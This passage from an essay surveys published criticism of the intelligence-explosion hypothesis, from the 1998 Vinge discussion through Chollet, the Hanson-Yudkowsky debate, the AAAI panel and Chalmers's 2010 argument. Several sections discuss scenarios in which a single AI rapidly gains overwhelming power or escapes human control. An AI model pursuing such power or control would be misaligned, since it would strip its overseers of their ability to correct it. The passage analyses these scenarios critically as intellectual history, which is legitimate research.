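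Horgan's one scientific argument is about the brain. Kurzweil had written that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan replies that neuroscientists and geneticists keep discovering deeper levels of complexity. He cites as evidence the meagre medical results in the ten years after the first draft of the human genome, repeated failures of targeted cancer drugs, and failed treatments for Alzheimer's disease.

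This passage meets all three requirements. Horgan quotes Kurzweil, denies a premise and gives reasons anyone can check. The reasons are not very good, though. Failing to cure a brain disease is weak evidence about how hard it is to copy what a healthy brain does. A better objection would be that a genome only builds a brain inside a cell and a developing body, so its length doesn't measure how much an engineer would need to understand. The premise also matters only if engineers plan to build AI by copying the brain, which Good's argument doesn't require.

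The rest of the post fails. Horgan writes that all the predictions "entail superintelligence and immortality", which is untrue of Good's prediction. He also concludes that nobody should take Kurzweil seriously, but one doubtful argument about the brain can't support that conclusion.

Aaron Saenz, a writer for the website Singularity Hub, replied that the field needed better critics. This is a reasonable judgement on most of the post, but it is a complaint about the quality of the criticism and does not show that supporters had no critics to answer. Horgan had even debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Singularity Summit.

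Readers can infer little from the magazine's name here because, according to a notice on the page, the post comes from a former blog network and gives the author's views, not necessarily the magazine's. Scientific American later published *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, which leaves open how far away Good's self-improving machine is.

### Chollet's essay

Chollet worked at Google and had created Keras, a popular software library for building neural networks. His essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", appeared in late 2017. Unlike Horgan's post, it was written by an expert and consists almost entirely of argument.

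Chollet argues that a better brain would not produce much better results on its own, because intelligence always belongs to a particular body, environment and culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, and children who grow up without human contact don't acquire language. People with exceptionally high IQs don't solve exceptionally large problems, which suggests to him that something other than the brain limits them. He also argues that no individual could build an AI alone, because that takes a whole civilization with its books, computers and accumulated science, and that a single AI would be equally unable to build one better than itself.

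Chollet adds that self-improving systems already exist and don't improve explosively. Scientists, for example, make better instruments, which help them do more science, yet he thinks the rate of progress has stayed roughly constant while the resources going into research have grown exponentially. He argues that whenever people improve one part of a system, another part becomes the bottleneck.

In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers Chollet's essay passage by passage. Chollet had complained on Twitter about getting only "braindead arguments and insults", and Yudkowsky hoped to give him something better. Yudkowsky agreed that Chollet's opening description was more or less what he himself had meant by a "seed AI", the machine that starts an intelligence explosion. But he denied that he, Bostrom or any other major technical writer held the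 belief Chollet attributed to them, that a mind can work independently of its surroundings.

Some of Chollet's arguments did badly. He had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist. Yudkowsky replied with a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the probability of heads on the next toss as

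(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, the rule gives 151/227, or about two thirds. It needs no prior information about which way the coin is biased, and it does only slightly worse than a fixed guess of one half if the coin is fair. A person is more general still, because a person would also notice a coin that alternates between heads and tails. The theorem averages over worlds that mostly have no patterns. In a world with patterns, some methods are more general than others, so Chollet's conclusion doesn't follow.

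Yudkowsky also argued that differences between people are too small to show what a much better mind could do. Relying on them would be like concluding from the cleverest chimpanzee that no human could reach the Moon. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that had recently taught itself the board game Go from nothing in three days and surpassed everything human players had learned. This is good evidence that a machine can do without accumulated human knowledge in a game with fixed rules, but weaker evidence about science, where a researcher can't run millions of experiments in three days.

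Chollet's argument about science held up better. Yudkowsky called it an "odd assertion" that progress had been linear over 10,000 years, and he thought a graph of world economic output refuted the claim that self-improving systems never grow exponentially. But he wrote "I broadly agree" about recent science, and blamed human bureaucracies. Evidence could settle their disagreement about the cause. Machines might avoid the problem if science has slowed because institutions waste effort, but they will face it too if discoveries get harder to make. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guessed that progress might speed up only 50 times. He gave no calculation for the 50, and a much smaller number would support Chollet's argument.

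Other researchers also responded to the essay, including Boaz (2017) in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, posted on a theoretical computer science blog three days after Yudkowsky's reply. Chollet's argument about science therefore meets all three requirements and drew replies, even though he published it himself and several of his supporting arguments are poor.

### What Chollet has said since

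On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2019, François Chollet called his argument against an intelligence explosion an intuition, not a proof of anything, which is a more modest claim than "impossibility". He compared an intelligence explosion to a device whose engine pushes harder the faster it goes. Air resistance would still limit its speed, he argued, and without air some other limit would apply. Yudkowsky had already answered this kind of reasoning in 2017 by pointing out that a supernova isn't infinitely hot either. A limit on growth is reassuring only if it is low, and Chollet did not say how low it would be.

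Chollet had better evidence for slow progress in science. He described work by Nielsen in which experts rated the significance of major discoveries from the past 100 to 150 years. If science were accelerating, significant discoveries should have become more frequent, but Nielsen's graph was flat. Chollet added that the numbers of papers and patents rise because more people work in science, so they measure the input to research rather than its output. He also said that for many people the Singularity is a belief system, and they take criticism of it as an attack on their identity. That may be true of the people who insulted him, but it doesn't describe Yudkowsky's reply.

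By 2024 Chollet gave a different reason. Sean Carroll, the physicist who runs Preposterous Universe, asked him about AI that programs a smarter AI. Chollet answered that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, can only combine programs like those they have already seen. He also said that automated searches for new neural network designs had never produced a widely used one. He cited his own test, ARC-AGI, as evidence that the models can't handle novelty. Its visual puzzles are easy for people and unlike anything in a model's training data. He predicted that GPT-5 would not be meaningfully better than GPT-4.

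Later events have undermined this reason. The GPT-5 forecast was wrong, and by January 2025 Chollet was explaining what it means to solve the first ARC-AGI test. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison quoted, he called it the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems, and wrote that failing it signifies a "near-total inability to adapt". In March 2026 he launched a harder version made of small video games without instructions, and said in Fast Company Middle East's *A top AI researcher explains the limitations of current models* that current models were "lost" in them. Less than six months later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet had said in March that even a nearly perfect score would not mean human-level intelligence, because the games take only minutes to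 learn, while people learn over decades.

None of this refutes the 2017 argument, because a machine that copes with unfamiliar games could still have to wait for experiments, chips and other people's decisions. Anyone who dismisses the essay because of the critic's GPT-5 forecast is judging his record instead of his reasons.

### Does science need critics?

In the 2009 discussion of Sotala's proposed paper, one commenter doubted that critics mattered. This person argued that normal technical science improves on some existing work and forgets the rest, and that new results make old publications look wrong or uninteresting. Another replied that science advances when people prove and disprove hypotheses, and that outsiders can see fatal flaws that insiders miss. They then argued about peer review. The first commenter called it quality control and thought that written public criticism comes from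 elsewhere. Someone else said that in their experience the useful criticism happened at conferences or in private conversation.

These are all personal impressions, but two of the points affect what a search of the literature can show. If useful criticism is often private, the published record contains only part of it. Naam, for example, wrote his essay after the host of Noahpinion had argued with him privately at length and persuaded him to write up his side. And if scientists mostly drop weak ideas without comment, a lack of published rebuttals could mean that experts found an idea unpromising or that they never looked at it. The doubt about critics goes too far, though. Nielsen's survey of discoveries measured scientific progress, and Chollet, a critic, applied the result to self-improving machines. Work that tests a premise of the hypothesis belongs in the record whether or not its authors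 had the Singularity in mind.

### What a citation count measures

A citation count is the number of later publications in a particular database that list a work among their references. In August 2026 the Australian National University's research page showed 427 citations for Chalmers's 2010 article, about 27 a year. The figure comes from SciVal, which draws on a database made up mainly of journals, conference papers and books, so it misses nearly all the blogs on which people argued about the Singularity. It may also miss citations to a reprint, which a database can count separately. The page lists a journal article, but the abstract begins "This chapter", probably because it was written for a reprint.

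The 427 citations are good evidence that academics did not ignore Chalmers's article, but each citing publication adds one to the total, whatever its author thinks of the article. Thorstad cites Chalmers to argue against him. Luuk is sceptical of a fast takeoff but cites Chalmers only as defending an "influential" argument. The commentaries invited by the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, including Dennett's, add to the count whether they agree with Chalmers or not. To find out how many of the citing publications disagree with the article, someone would have to read the passages that cite it.

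Even a citation from one critic to another can be misleading. Luuk cites a 2019 paper by Chollet for its definition of intelligence, but not the 2017 essay in which Chollet attacks the intelligence explosion. Chollet's point about counting papers also applies to citations, which increase when more people work on a subject, even if those people settle nothing.

A low citation count doesn't refute an idea either, which is a further problem for Carrico's appeal to citation indexes. The idea may be new, or its author may have published in places the databases don't cover. Good's article attracted little interest when it came out, though its argument was as strong then as it is now, when critics routinely quote it.

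Lists of criticisms also have gaps. The LessWrong Wiki's *Perspectives on intelligence explosion*, a list kept by the supporters' own community, has 14 entries under "Criticism" and nine under "Debate", mostly blog posts, interviews and discussions. Unlike a citation count, it gives some replies alongside the criticisms, such as Hanson's reaction to Stross and four responses to GiveWell's critique. But the number of entries overstates the opposition to an intelligence explosion, because some, such as "Risks from AI and Charitable Giving", are largely about where to donate money. The page also refers readers elsewhere for a more up-to-date list.

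Luuk's survey of critiques cites 17 works, nearly all of them academic papers, book chapters or preprints. Some are not criticisms. Two are by Chalmers, and two are surveys of "AI risk skepticism" written or co-written by Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who himself warns that AI is dangerous. The list includes nothing published before 2010, so it omits Hanson's 1998 collection and Nordmann's 2008 article.

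The two lists share only the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, which the wiki dates to 2008 and Luuk cites as a 2013 book. A reader with only one list might think that criticism began after Chalmers's article (from Luuk's) or that academic journals had published none (from the wiki's).

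## What criticism existed before 2010?

Most of the early criticism came from people who liked the idea of a Singularity. They published much of it on websites and email lists.

### The 1998 discussion

In August 1998, Hanson announced that he had asked 34 people for comments of up to 1,500 words on Vinge's writings (Hanson 1998, *Upcoming Vinge Singularity Discussion*). The 13 who wrote included Hanson, Bostrom, More, Sandberg, Nielsen, Yudkowsky and the science fiction writers Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick. Many were transhumanists, but at least nine disputed some part of Vinge's account.

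Hanson also published the full list of invitees, and many of the most eminent did not comment. Good, whose argument Vinge had built on, did not contribute. Neither did the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the economist Hal Varian, Moravec or Drexler. Hanson didn't record whether they refused or never answered. The collection therefore shows what well-informed sympathisers thought, but provides little evidence of opinion in AI research or economics.

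### Is the future after superintelligence unknowable?

Vinge had written that things would be "completely unknowable" once superhuman minds existed, and the commenters attacked this claim more than any other. That surprised Vinge, because in earlier conversations people had mostly doubted that anyone could build a machine with a human-level mind.

Bostrom began by separating three claims: that technology will at some point develop extremely fast ("Verticality"), that people will create superhuman minds ("Superintelligence"), and that beyond some point nobody can predict anything, except perhaps what follows directly from physics ("Unpredictability"). Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom doubted Unpredictability even if the other two were true. He argued that it was a very strong claim because it meant that knowledge of the future was impossible to get, so nobody would have any reason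 to try to make the Singularity go well.

Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several superintelligences competed, he thought, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. He also argued that people would create the first superintelligence and could influence its values, which it would then have no reason to change. A forecaster could therefore list the values its makers were likely to hold and expect the world to settle into whatever state best satisfied one of them. He called this the "track hypothesis". He admitted that it might be hard to imagine living in such a state or to work out the details, for example how to arrange matter to produce the most pleasure.

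The weak step concerns values. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but only if someone made a serious mistake. Much of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* is about how easily that could happen. If the makers can't control a superintelligence's values, we can predict very little from the makers' preferences. The other predictions don't depend on this step, however, and a few sound predictions are enough to refute the claim that none are possible.

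Hanson attacked Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish. A goldfish can't understand people because it can't think abstractly at all, but people can, and they already have sciences of the mind. Groups of people also manage systems that no single member understands. Nielsen added that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would win, but it was reasonable to think it very likely. He also pointed out that physics limits every mind, and that people can discover new limits without new physics. For example, in 1982 researchers proved from facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

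Vinge partly conceded to Hanson and restated his position as two points: superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. Over the previous five or ten years, he had come to find a view like Hanson's more plausible. He suggested that the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's, while the unconscious part supplied extraordinarily good intuition.

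On the second day of the open debate, Hanson wrote that Vinge had "mostly satisfied" him on this point. Vinge, the best-known advocate of the idea, had publicly weakened one of its central claims in response to the criticism.

### Would intelligence speed up growth?

Benford's objection was a single remark from physics. Any singularity, he wrote, can be made non-singular by adding "a simple resistive term", and in the real world there always is one. A small example shows what this means. Let x grow according to

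dx/dt = x² − ε · x³

and start at x = 1. If ε is zero, x becomes infinite at time 1. If ε is 0.001, the negative term stops the growth at x = 1,000. But x still passes 500 at about time 1.005, compared with 0.998 when there is no resistance. The infinity has gone, and someone living through the rise would hardly notice the difference. To predict a slow change Benford needed a large resistive term, and he gave only general grounds for expecting one, such as breakdowns and the hostility of the people left behind. Vinge agreed that nothing would become infinite. He disagreed about the people left behind, because he thought superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and not depend on anyone else's.

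Hanson objected in more detail that improvements tend to get harder, because people usually make the easiest ones first. He imagined an engineer that repeatedly makes itself 1 percent smarter. If every step were equally hard, each would take less time than the last, and intelligence would become infinite at a finite date. Hanson noted that schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and that factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen for a century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law had not sped up, because the designs had become harder too.

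He then argued that a gain in intelligence lowers the cost of some kinds of production once, so output jumps once and need not grow any faster afterwards. A larger economy might well grow faster, but this had been happening for thousands of years and gave no reason to expect a sudden break with the trend.

This is a good objection to Vinge's inference from smarter minds to faster growth, but it is weaker against machines that people can copy, because then the number of workers grows as well as their ability. Sandberg (2009) reviewed the growth models available a decade later and found that even small increasing returns tended to produce radical growth, and that copyable minds would probably make growth extremely rapid. Hanson had already allowed for spurts of growth once minds could reproduce faster than human bodies do.

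More, a transhumanist who said he looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI but questioned whether much greater intelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make themselves cleverer. He argued that a very fast mind would still have to wait for experiments and would need money and the cooperation of slower people and organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone saw much improvement in productivity.

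The comparison with human beings is the weakest part of More's case, because a programmer can rewrite software and test it the same afternoon, and nobody can do that with a brain. His point about delay is much stronger, since it applies even if superintelligence arrives suddenly. To answer it, a supporter would have to show that machines could do without most of the slow parts of the economy. Vinge replied that he expected a very fast transition because computers could run simulations faster than brains can. He hoped he was wrong, since a slow transition would be "ever so much safer".

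Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, suspected that forecasters were choosing their curves badly. They had plotted population until it slowed, then energy use until that slowed too, then expansion into space, which they left for computer memory and speed before it had time to slow. He argued that they always watch whatever is about to peak and then see all of history as leading up to it. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge granted the habit but thought computing was a special case because of its plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. That is a fair answer, but it makes his argument depend on that connection rather than on the curve.

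Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, raised a similar doubt at the 2007 Singularity Summit. According to Reason (2007), he pointed out that neither life expectancy nor world output was accelerating, and that output had grown at a steady 1.6 percent a year for a century. (This figure fits output per person better than total output.) Kurzweil replied that his projections were mainly about information technology, and that output figures don't capture improvements in quality. An Apple II computer cost $2,275 in 1977, while a far better iMac cost $1,149 thirty years later. Kurzweil is right about quality, but if the acceleration is confined to information technology, he needs a further argument to show that it would lead to a break in human history.

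### How the 1998 debate ended

With unknowability mostly settled, Hanson wanted the open debate to focus on timing. He noted that progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years while human brains stayed the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on the rate of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, answered that computers still made up a tiny share of the world's total thinking power, and that the effect would come once they dominated it. Hanson replied that even then the economy might double every two years, which was probably too slow for Vinge's scenario.

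Hanson also examined the speed explosion, in which machines design faster machines in ever shorter times. He called Yudkowsky's version the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. But the argument implied that hardware should improve faster when more people work on it, and Hanson saw no sign that doubling times had shortened as the field expanded. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the scenario only as an illustration. He said it did not describe "a plausible situation", because nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever. He still believed in the explosion because he thought a machine could become more intelligent as well as faster.

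The debate failed in its main purpose of testing one well-defined claim. Hanson (1998), in *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, had passed on Vinge's warning that teaching might make his answers slow or brief. When Vinge wrote, he repeated his two points and ranked possible futures by likelihood. He put a very fast takeoff first, followed by a future with no Singularity because people never learn to manage complex software. Hanson gave up, concluding that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that big changes would come with superhumans, and that Vinge would not defend his views on how soon or how fast.

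A few days earlier, in an exchange quoted by Hanson (1998) in *Re*, Yudkowsky had said that Vinge's view was correct but too abstract to debate until someone turned it into a specific model with assumptions that others could challenge. This explains the failure better than hostility or ignorance does, since everyone involved had read Vinge and most admired him. Fifteen years later, an academic publisher published part of Hanson's collection in *The Transhumanist Reader*, with comments from eight of the thirteen commenters.

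### Would software keep up with hardware?

In 1998 Vinge also offered an argument against his own position. He asked readers to imagine that it was 2050, the Singularity had not happened, and an analyst had to explain why this had been obvious all along. His suggested explanation, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", was that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each doubling of computer power would then add the same amount to what software can do. A thousandfold improvement in hardware would add only about ten times that amount, so exponential progress in hardware would produce only steady progress in software.

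Vinge also suggested watching how engineers build large systems. He would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint if they kept writing exact instructions, but thought the Singularity more likely if they turned to unpredictable, biological methods. Today's neural networks learn their behaviour from data instead of following line-by-line instructions, so by this test the Singularity looks more likely.

Hofstadter's Stanford symposium on 1 April 2000, "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?", discussed software. The announcement, which Engelbart (2000) forwarded in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special*, listed Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy among the sponsors. It described new books by Kurzweil and Moravec as surrealistic and often shocking, but "not the works of crackpots". Kurzweil and Moravec faced an audience and a panel that included John Holland, who invented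 genetic algorithms, which improve programs by a process modelled on natural selection, and John Koza, who had extended the method.

Holland thought that AI would not get far without a much better theory of intelligence. He compared it with fusion power, which he believed had not succeeded, despite five decades and billions in government spending, because the theory was not good enough. Koza estimated from his own experiments that evolving a program to match one second of brain activity took about 10¹⁵ operations, or nearly four months on a computer performing a hundred million operations a second. Kurzweil replied that once a program has learned something, people can copy it without repeating the work, which answers most of Koza's objection. His reply to Holland was weaker. He had said that software was also improving exponentially, but when Holland asked why, he mentioned only better programming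 tools.

The argument about pace got only part of the afternoon, because the panel also debated whether to give up dangerous technologies, as Bill Joy had come to argue. Hofstadter also hadn't invited any of the familiar opponents who think that intelligence requires a biological brain. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology group that publicized the event, called it "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years" in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*. This is praise from supporters, but it also suggests that they had few debates to compare it with.

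Later that year Jaron Lanier, who had popularized the term "virtual reality", published "One Half a Manifesto" on the website Edge. In it he attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, including the belief that computers would soon become masters of life and matter. Lanier accepted that hardware was improving exponentially, but denied that software was. He thought programs were getting slower and more bloated as chips got faster, almost a Moore's law in reverse. He argued that people can't write large programs that work reliably, and that faster machines don't help them do it. He expected a Windows crash to stop any robots that set out to consume humanity.

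In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied with an example from his own business. In 1985, a speech-recognition program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 and needed hours of training. By 2000, a far more accurate program with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50. This was a better answer than he had given Holland, but it is only one product, and speech-recognition programs learn from recordings, so they benefit directly from faster chips and more data. Lanier was talking about software that people write by hand. His objection was reasonable against a forecast based only on hardware, but it has lost much of its force because engineers found a way to make capable systems without writing them by hand.

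### Hofstadter's complaint about his colleagues

In 2006 Hofstadter spoke at the first Singularity Summit, at Stanford. The summit's programme, as quoted in *Is the singularity near?* (2006), described an "event horizon" beyond which models of the future are no longer reliable. According to *Ribo, Ribit, Robot, Rabbit, Reboot*, a blog post about his talk, he was sceptical of the short timescales and thought that promises such as immortality damaged the movement's credibility. But he also worried that mainstream scientists were not taking the core ideas seriously and had found no serious arguments against the plausible parts. He told an interviewer in 2007 that Kurzweil and Moravec mixed good ideas with crazy ones so thoroughly that they were very hard to separate.

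Hofstadter's impression is one of the better pieces of evidence for neglect, because he was not a supporter and wanted the objections to exist. But it was based only on the people he knew. The 1998 comments contained several serious arguments, which a cognitive scientist asking his colleagues could easily have missed.

Hofstadter's own objections were often about what he wanted. In a 2008 interview linked from Slashdot's *Douglas Hofstadter Looks At the Future*, he said that a world with real AI would be too alien for him, and that he preferred one in which computers were "still very very stupid". He also thought that Kurzweil's fear of death had clouded his scientific judgement. That may be true, but it gives no reason to doubt Kurzweil's premises. Hofstadter had believed that machines could in principle match people, but had counted on that being very far off. *Douglas Hofstadter changes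 his mind on deep learning and AI* collects statements from 2023 in which he expected AI to eclipse human beings soon and described the collapse of his old belief as traumatic.

### IEEE Spectrum asks the experts

*IEEE Spectrum*'s June 2008 special report, which included Nordmann's attack, was the widest collection of expert opinion up to then. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, lists some of the other contributors. Vinge explained how to recognise an approaching Singularity, Hanson wrote on its economics, and the neuroscientist Christof Koch discussed what is known about the brain. Horgan argued that nobody would recreate consciousness in a computer any time soon, because neuroscientists don't know how the firing of brain cells becomes thought. If he was right, uploading is a long way off. His argument doesn't apply to the intelligence explosion,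 because Good's machine has to be able to design machines but doesn't have to be conscious.

The magazine also asked well-known people for short statements, and critics still quote the psychologist Steven Pinker's. He saw "not the slightest reason" to believe in a coming singularity. He argued that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible, citing the domed cities, jet packs and nuclear-powered cars he had been promised as a child. He added that processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

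Pinker's remark about imagination is true but misdirected, since Vinge, Good and Kurzweil had all given arguments, and none relied on being able to picture the result. The failed predictions are a reason for caution about futurists in general. Pinker disputes a premise only in his last point, where he denies that enough computing power will produce intelligence. This is a fair objection to a forecast based on hardware alone, and Lanier had made it eight years earlier and given reasons. Pinker wrote only a few sentences and did not mention machines that improve machines.

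Jeff Hawkins, the inventor of the PalmPilot, thought that machines would never quickly become extremely intelligent by designing one another, because intelligence comes largely from experience and each machine would need training in its own field. Supporters could reply, as Kurzweil had to Koza, that one machine's training can be copied to the next. Gordon Moore, after whom Moore's law is named, called himself a sceptic but admitted he didn't know why.

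### Could one project outrun the world?

Hanson returned to the question of speed in November 2008, in a debate with Yudkowsky published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought that AI would probably arrive within a century and would be enormously important. They disagreed most about whether a single AI could go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful suddenly and without warning. Hanson put the chance below 1 percent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 percent.

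Sandberg asked in 1998 how small a group could be and still keep developing technology indefinitely. He guessed that the answer lay between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. Hanson turned this into a thought experiment about a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that are good for improving one another. The company plans to keep the improvements secret, use each generation of tools to build the next, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of succeeding.

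The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team had skilled people, the right technology and a head start of many years on almost everyone else. Yet Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

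Hanson's other evidence was the history of growth. By his figures, which Bostrom later used, the human economy doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and gathering, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would mean a doubling about every two weeks. Hanson accepted that growth could speed up this much, but he disputed that one project would capture the gains. When farming and industry began, knowledge leaked to other groups, who shared in the growth. He listed factors that decide how far a winner pulls ahead, such as how easily rivals can copy, whether they use common standards, and whether success depends on a few crucial choices or many small ones. Information had become leakier over time, which he thought "seems to bode well".

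Yudkowsky replied that farming was the wrong comparison. He preferred the first self-copying molecule, whose descendants took over the planet, and the human brain, which gave one species an advantage that chimpanzees could not copy. He argued that Engelbart's tools had helped his team with part of its work but left their brains unchanged, while an AI that rewrote itself would improve its own ability to make further improvements. He added this to Hanson's list as "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output turns into its own resources or design.

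He also used the first nuclear reactor to show how much a small difference can matter. Enrico Fermi's team built it layer by layer in 1942. Any reaction died out until the reactor reached a certain size. Just above that size, each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought nobody should expect an AI to keep improving at its old rate after crossing a similar threshold.

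The reply weakens the Engelbart example, which is a single case in which humans did all the thinking. But it doesn't show that an AI would have a threshold like the reactor's, or that one project would cross it alone. Fermi could calculate where the threshold lay because physicists had measured how neutrons behave, and Yudkowsky had no such measurements for intelligence. Hanson pressed this point repeatedly, objecting that Yudkowsky had invented new concepts to describe an event that had never happened instead of using concepts already tested on many cases. Yudkowsky answered that past cases can't settle what happens when their underlying causes change. Both are partly right, which is probably why neither could persuade the other.

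The exchange tapered off in December. Hanson published a post asking what the core argument was, and Yudkowsky responded with a list of his beliefs, warning in the title that he was not giving his reasons. They debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, which favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote a long technical report that tried to put the question in economic terms, asking what returns a mind gets from investing its abilities in improving itself. Hanson had been requesting this kind of analysis since 1998.

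The debate was serious criticism by any reasonable standard, and it concerned the strongest version of the hypothesis. A reader who looked only in journals would not have found it. (The journals had something, including Theodore Modis's early papers on whether the growth curves fit the data.)

### The AAAI panel

AI researchers as a profession had said very little about the hypothesis up to this point. In 2006, Kurzweil told senior members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that machines would pass the Turing test, by holding a conversation like a person's, within about 25 years, according to notes by Chao and Aggarwal (2006, *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*). Two years later the association's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI, partly because of growing public talk about superintelligent machines. Its members included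 well-known researchers such as Tom Mitchell, Andrew Ng and Barbara Grosz. After several months of discussion, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had agreed on rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman, published a short report that August. It recorded "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity, and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and check the behaviour of complex systems. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" and technical work on how likely the different versions were.

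According to the chairs, the participants had reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. This counts against Yudkowsky's assumption that the panel's sceptics hadn't looked at the arguments, although the report doesn't say what they read or whether it included his work. It also doesn't say which step in Good's reasoning they rejected. They may have thought that human-level AI was centuries away, or that each improvement would be harder than the last, and a supporter would need different evidence to answer each objection. The report is good evidence of what leading researchers believed in 2009, but it is less useful as criticism than Benford's one sentence about a resistive term.

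The report's most useful part is its request for a better definition, which came close to what Hanson had concluded eleven years earlier. The chairs had called the text an interim report, and *Singularity Hypotheses* reprinted it in 2012, still in its interim form.

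## What did philosophers and scientists say when they were invited to respond?

The AAAI panel had asked for a better definition of "intelligence explosion", and Chalmers gave one in his 2010 article. In 2012, the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 commentaries, including critics' responses to his definition.

### Chalmers's argument

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is superintelligence. His argument has three premises:

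- *Equivalence*: people will create AI before long.
- *Extension*: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
- *Amplification*: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

If all three premises are true, there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much more cautious timeline than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. He thought human-level AI was more likely than not by 2100 but would have been surprised to see it before 2040.

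Chalmers's premises hold only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers kept this definition narrow on purpose, because if a defeater were anything that prevents a singularity, he would only be saying that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it.

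He gives two arguments for the equivalence premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and a close emulation would behave as intelligently as the original. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster.

The extension premise depends on an extendible method, Chalmers's term for one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be extendible either, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm, so Chalmers expects AI built in those ways to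 lead to AI+.

The amplification premise is Good's own reasoning, and it depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. This says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the one before. After n generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of 1.1ⁿ, which passes 100 at the 49th generation. Now suppose returns diminish, so that a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The total is

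1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

No generation of machines would then get more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point. Both cases begin with the same 10 percent improvement, and Good's few sentences do not establish which is right.

Chalmers knew this, and called diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of their kind. He answered that small differences in ability often lead to large differences in what people design. His example was Alan Turing, who was only somewhat more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This is weak support for the thesis. Turing's computer was far less intelligent than Turing, so the example doesn't show that a cleverer designer produces a proportionately cleverer machine.

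Chalmers wrote that when the argument is set out this way, "one can see just what opponents need to deny". Someone who thinks brains are not machines denies one of the supports for the first premise, while someone who thinks improvements get harder denies the third. Someone who thinks people will ban the research accepts all three premises but predicts a defeater. Chalmers himself guessed that this was the most likely way for a singularity not to happen. In 1998, Hanson had tried to get a claim this definite from Vinge, without success.

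### Who took part in the symposium

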